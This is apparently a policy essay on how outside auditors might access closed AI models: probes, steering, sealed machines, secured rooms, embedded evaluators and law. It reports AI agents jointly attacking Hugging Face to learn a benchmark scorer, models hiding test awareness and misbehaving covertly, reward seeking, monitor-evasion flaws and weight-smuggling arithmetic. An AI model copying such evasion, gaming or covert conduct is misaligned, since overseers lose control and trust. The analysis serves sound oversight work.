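A fairer comparison would have four groups of teams: one with both the weights and the data, one with only the weights, one with only the data, and one with neither. Several teams in each group would show how much the results depended on luck or skill. Teams with the weights can read activations, but an interface could also provide those, so testing whether auditors need to hold the weights would require a fifth group. This group could run any analysis on the model through something like NNsight but could not copy the weights. If it did as well as the teams with only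 the weights, a good interface would be enough for that task.

### How much does each extra layer help?

Goyal and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on lie detection. They used conversations with four open models, from Mistral 24B to Qwen 72B. Some conversations included a system instruction to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

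The researchers gave their probes access in stages, as in their other simulated audits: first the question and reply, then a summary of the word probabilities, then hidden layers, starting near the model's output. They also varied the size of the probes and the number of training conversations, which ranged from 100 to 3,000.

Each probe's score measures how well it separated lies from honest replies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Using 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, the score was 0.90. Using one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000.

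The benefit of full access depended on the model and the type of lie. It added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. Access to the hidden layers made the probes worse on one new type, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

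These results are encouraging for anyone building an interface to run a known test. The probes used an average over each reply, compressed to 256 numbers per layer. At 16 bits per number, one layer's data for 3,000 conversations takes up about 1.5 MB, which a developer could export with little risk to the weights.

The probe results are much weaker evidence about exploration. The researchers chose the question, collected labelled examples of lies and gave every probe the same task. An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no labelled examples of it and may not know what to look for. The method also didn't allow the next question to depend on earlier results, and it didn't involve steering the model or examining its weights. Goyal and colleagues list adaptive questions and access to the weights among possible extensions, and acknowledge that other techniques might achieve more with the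 same access.

In the investigation above, the auditor's most useful discovery was that the first probe had partly learned to detect fake company names. A probe can make this mistake and still score well on its own test, so someone has to notice the problem and try something else, as the auditor did. The failure on new types of lie suggests that this work matters.

### Apollo's case for activations and steering

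Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on a model's words. Its strongest figures come from Mythos Preview, which showed awareness of being tested more often without writing it down (6.5%) than in writing (0.8%). To detect the unwritten awareness, Anthropic used probes made from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that describes activations in words. A related Anthropic tool, the natural language autoencoder, later produced explanations with signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time.

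These percentages depend on the tools being accurate. Nobody has an independent record of when a model recognises a test, so some of the gap between 0.8% and 6.5% could be false alarms. An outside evaluator could look for mistakes by running the probes on new prompts and building rival probes, but would have to trust the scores if given nothing else.

The stronger evidence comes from changing what a model appears to believe and observing its behaviour. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of versions of o3. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary interfaces don't let testers edit a model's reasoning, but a developer could add that feature without exposing activations.

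Written reasoning is no help when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore suppressed the internal signals for test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same ability. It asks developers to provide the following:

- unedited written reasoning
- permission to fine-tune the model
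- versions with weaker safeguards
- activations
- an interface for steering the model away from test awareness, if the developer uses such steering itself.

Apollo also argues that outsiders should by default get the same level of access as the developer's own evaluators. It expects that protected, isolated environments could provide the sensitive kinds of access, though it leaves the technical details to other researchers. Apollo makes a strong case for giving outsiders access to activations and steering, but not for giving them the model itself, because none of the access it proposes requires a copy of the weights.

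An interface that offers only the developer's own steering direction would be too limited. If that direction had partly captured fake company names, every outside evaluator would repeat the developer's mistake. Evaluators need to be able to find and test their own directions, which brings back the problem of getting approval for each new idea.

### Could faster review solve the problem?

Developers may not need a person to read every request. An intervention graph lists each operation and saved value before anything runs. NNsight can already calculate the size of an experiment's arrays in advance, to help researchers find bugs. A host could use the same calculation to count how much data a request would export, approve small requests automatically, and send large ones to a person.

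The size limit would be the main protection for the weights. The six steps above export about 5 MB. If the auditor makes 50 attempts for each one that works, the total is about 250 MB, or 0.1% of a 200 GB model. At worst, malicious code could use that allowance to smuggle out almost two matrices of width 8,192. A developer might accept this risk from an auditor who has signed a contract, especially if the host logs every export.

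A size limit doesn't help if malicious code escapes from the sealed machine. Allowing only approved operations makes escape harder but research more awkward. The vLLM-Lens paper reports that intervention graphs were difficult to debug, and its own tool needs new code for each new kind of operation. The paper also reports that AI coding agents can add this code fairly easily, but someone would still have to check it because it would run in the same software that handles the weights.

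AI agents could also do the exploring. NNsight's developers already publish instructions for coding agents on how to use it. An agent inside the sealed machine could try hundreds of analyses overnight and give the auditor a short report, without exporting any intermediate results. The auditor would then have to trust the agent to notice what a good researcher would notice. A capable agent is also a security risk, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so the machine would have to contain the agent as well as protect the weights.

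An interface could expose information that developers and auditors want to keep secret. To send an experiment to NDIF, a researcher first downloads a version of the model that has its structure but not its weights. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees warned that any such interface would reveal a lot about a closed model's architecture, including the number and sizes of its parts. Developers may object to this, but handing over the weights would reveal the same information and much more. Auditors who don't want the developer to learn what they suspect could hide their code in an enclave, as long as the exports stay small.

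Even instant approval would not satisfy a researcher who wants to export 16 TB of activations. The usual reason for exporting them is to train a new tool, and that tool can stay on the machine that holds its training data. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions would take up about 2 GB, which is too much for a tight export limit. A transcoder is more sensitive because it learns to imitate what a layer does to its input. Someone with good transcoders for every layer would have an approximate copy of a large part of the model.

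Researchers who leave these tools in the machine can use them only for as long as the developer keeps it running.

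## Who can be trusted with the weights, and on what terms?

Sealed machines can't yet support every test auditors want to run. Until they can, deeper access to a closed model depends on contracts, vetting and physical security. The main arrangements differ in what auditors can do, what could leak, and how much outsiders can trust the result.

| Arrangement | What auditors can do with the weights | What could leak | Independence of the result |
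|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on the evaluator's systems | Anything, for as long as they keep the copy | The whole model | High |
| Secured room at the developer | Potentially anything, during visits | The model, if someone smuggles it out | Medium, because the developer controls the room |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Whatever comparable employees can do | Trade secrets they see or overhear | Medium, and may fall as they get to know the staff |
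| Government facility | Potentially anything | The whole model | High towards the developer, lower towards the government |
| Tests run by the developer, with outside review | Nothing directly | The auditors' tests | Low |
| Open-weight stand-in | Anything, but on a different model | Nothing secret | High, but the result may not apply to the closed model |

### Giving the evaluator a copy

Auditors who have a copy of the weights can keep their tests secret without special hardware, because they run the tests on their own machines. Trask and colleagues considered this way of protecting benchmark questions, but knew of no outside evaluator who had received a leading model's unencrypted weights for that purpose.

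They also write that many evaluators do get direct access to weights for other high-stakes tests, such as steering or training probes, but they give no examples. Evaluators with this access tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its employees, so the remark is weak evidence that independent organisations receive copies of the weights.

Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the model soon leaked. Even if every custodian is careful, the risk grows with the number of copies and the time people keep them. Suppose each evaluator has a 1% chance per year of leaking its copy, a figure invented for illustration. If five evaluators keep their copies for ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If a single evaluator deletes its copy after three months, the chance is about 0.25%. Time limits can therefore matter as much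 as choosing trustworthy people.

Time limits are hard to enforce once an evaluator has a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend checking an evaluator's security before granting access, making login details expire automatically, and requiring evaluators to destroy data afterwards. A developer can confirm that a login no longer works, but not that an evaluator has deleted every copy of the weights.

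### How the RUSI taskforce rates the risks

Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of different kinds of access to closed models. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly. The table shows four of the access types and five of the eight risks.

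| Access | Model theft | Manipulation of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

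Even sending queries carries some risk of theft, through distillation. So a developer can't eliminate the risk by refusing deeper access.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The ratings are based on expert judgement and published research because there are few public records of how often evaluators cause leaks. Google supported the project. It doesn't cover government evaluators.

The ratings' main limitation for choosing between the arrangements above is that they don't depend on where the work happens. Reading a model's internals gets the same rating whether the auditor downloads the weights or uses a guarded computer with no internet connection, even though the risk of theft is very different.

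### A secured room at the developer

Other industries often let outsiders inspect valuable secrets without taking them away. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe several examples. (Charnock also led the earlier paper on levels of access.)

- In American patent cases, a company's opponents can inspect its source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices. They can't remove copies, and someone logs every inspection.
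- Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank and can read its systems but not change them.
- At American facilities for highly classified intelligence, visitors hand in their electronic devices, and staff escort anyone without a security clearance.

An AI developer could put a model on computers with no outside connection and let auditors run any code they like. Nobody would have to review the code first, because it couldn't send anything out. The developer would only have to check what the auditors carried out of the room. This would suit exploratory interpretability and tamper-resistance tests, which both involve a lot of trial and error.

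A 200 GB model fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and copying it at 1 GB per second takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The developer would therefore need to block the computers' ports, and visitors would have to accept searches.

Auditors also have reason to be wary of such a room, because the developer owns the computers and could record every command. It would then learn what the auditors suspect and how they test for it. An enclave inside the room could hide the tests from the developer.

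Security checks can also give the developer control over the findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest that company lawyers could review evaluators' notes, or that a third party could hold the notes in escrow. But they warn that too much control over notes and records could make an assessment less independent, or at least less credible. Both sides would probably be safest agreeing in advance which information is secret, so that the developer can remove sensitive details such as a weight matrix but can't remove conclusions it finds embarrassing.

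### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work at the developer's offices with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

METR found that changing one software setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from a different program, and so avoid monitoring. Another flaw left subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Both flaws were in the software around the model, so METR couldn't have found them by studying a copy of the weights.

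Charnock and colleagues want developers to host evaluators continuously. They propose these terms:

- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers.
- The company grants further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must explain.
- Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months and decide what it says.
- The company can remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad.
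- Evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body.

Continuous inspection has precedents. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and bank examiners are permanently based at the largest banks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to giving an outside team desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar commitment.

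These proposals would give evaluators deep access to models but not their own copies. Charnock and colleagues include white-box access to checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, for evaluators who study alignment. They also recommend restricting copies that leave the site.

Access to training checkpoints could be more useful than a copy of the finished model. As OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, the rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from Apollo Research that scheming can increase during training and then stop being visible, so someone who receives only the final weights might never learn that it happened.

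### What developers fear

Embedded evaluators may learn secrets unrelated to their assessment by overhearing conversations or seeing how engineers solve problems, and nobody can make them forget what they learn. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

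Under strict enough rules, evaluators might pose less risk than employees, who can often move directly to a competitor. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom American prosecutors accused in 2025 of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Evaluators could still steal secrets, but a developer that trusts hundreds of employees with them needs a better reason than the possibility of theft to refuse three well-vetted outsiders.

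Developers also worry about lawsuits. After Capital One, an American bank, suffered a data breach, a court ordered it to hand over a security consultant's report. An evaluator's notes could end up in court the same way. If embedded assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them.

### What could make evaluators less independent

Evaluators who spend years at a company may become friends with its staff or hope to work there. Rotating them reduces this risk, but new arrivals have to learn the company's systems from scratch, and there are few qualified people to rotate. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company could periodically review the embedded team's findings.

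Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems, from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Their experiments suggest that extra queries or computing power can partly replace access to a model's internals, so developers and auditors can sometimes bargain. A developer that refuses to show its model's activations could offer the auditor far more queries instead. But extra queries can't replace access to the weights when a test has to change them or compare two versions of them.

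### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outsiders can learn from records without access to the main model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR researchers did the work with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

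OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked the investigators to add. The questions covered which models were involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything or worked together, and whether the hacking benchmark they were taking had contributed.

The visit was supposed to last two days. At first OpenAI gave the team about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board the agents had used.

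To check whether important transcripts were missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors who depend on a developer for data can often do a similar check if they have two sets of records to compare.

They concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. But they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also had to ask OpenAI for data from its infrastructure instead of looking for it themselves.

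Two of the most important questions were out of scope: how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators could study the first by comparing checkpoints and the second by running the model in new situations. They would need access to the model, but could do this work without taking it out of OpenAI's offices. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

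The team also depended on OpenAI for its tools. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI raised its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. Three people could not read all the text, so much of the analysis was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose transcripts the team was investigating. METR says these agents were often unreliable and probably made mistakes that nobody caught. Another company's model would have been more independent, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

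METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report says so.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but any evaluator whose next investigation depends on an invitation will feel this pressure, however honest its staff are. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access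 and editorial freedom as the American agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

### A government facility

Governments have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience defending secrets from foreign spies. A government laboratory with a copy of a model could also test it on classified information about weapons without showing that information to the developer.

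Government institutes already test many models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the British institute assessed 30 in two years, and its American counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Neither fact shows how often, if ever, the institutes held the weights.

A developer might worry that a government would keep a copy of the weights for its own use, since armies and intelligence agencies also want powerful AI. As a safeguard, the developer could keep half of the decryption key, so that the laboratory could run the model only while both sides agreed. But the developer could then stop a test it didn't like, so the agreement would have to say when it may withdraw its half.

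Choosing the inspectors is another source of conflict. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, needs a country's consent before it can assign a particular inspector there. This rule is partly meant to protect industrial secrets. An AI developer could ask for the same right, but might use it to keep out the most demanding inspectors.

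### Letting the developer run the tests

A developer can keep full control of its weights by running an outsider's tests itself. Charnock and colleagues mention this as a first step towards outside evaluation of checkpoints. This approach is quick and takes few resources, but the developer sees the tests and could train later models to pass them. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate its worst-case risks, outside reviewers could recommend improvements but couldn't try a better attack themselves.

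A fixed set of tests can also miss a problem that someone free to investigate might find. Charnock and colleagues describe an experimental Anthropic model that sought rewards at the expense of its intended task. Anthropic's automated tests didn't detect severe misalignment in it, but it was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, a behaviour no one could have discovered without first thinking of that scenario.

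### Using an open model instead

Researchers can avoid the custody problem by studying a model that anyone can download. On common benchmarks, open-weight models are about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability tested. That is close enough for studying weaknesses that most language models share.

Studying an open model can't reveal whether a particular closed model contains a backdoor or why its agents attacked someone. Two models with similar scores may have learned very different behaviour because their developers used different data and rewards. The more an audit concerns one company's training, the less useful an open model is as a substitute.

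Developers could offer a closer substitute by giving auditors the weights of their older models. After a year, a closed model may be little better than the best open model, so a thief would gain much less by stealing it. The older model would probably still have more in common with the developer's current model than another developer's model does. The developer would have to make sure that the older model didn't reveal design secrets still in use, and that open models had caught up in dangerous subjects such as biology.

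### What the law requires

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having independent outside evaluators test their models. Hurel and colleagues explain that the companies must give these evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, the access includes the model's internals and versions without safeguards. But the code doesn't define appropriate access, so a company could argue that an interface to the activations is enough.

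Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, through an interface or other suitable technical means, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The request can include source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The article doesn't mention weights, so it is unclear whether the Commission could demand a copy of them. The article also gives no rights to auditors whom the Commission hasn't appointed.

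In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the provisions quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the auditor must check whether the company complies with the law's requirements, such as publishing a framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could do much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff. The quoted provisions don't mention access to the weights.

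California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this duty, because the law's definition of such incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. METR was able to investigate because OpenAI allowed it to.
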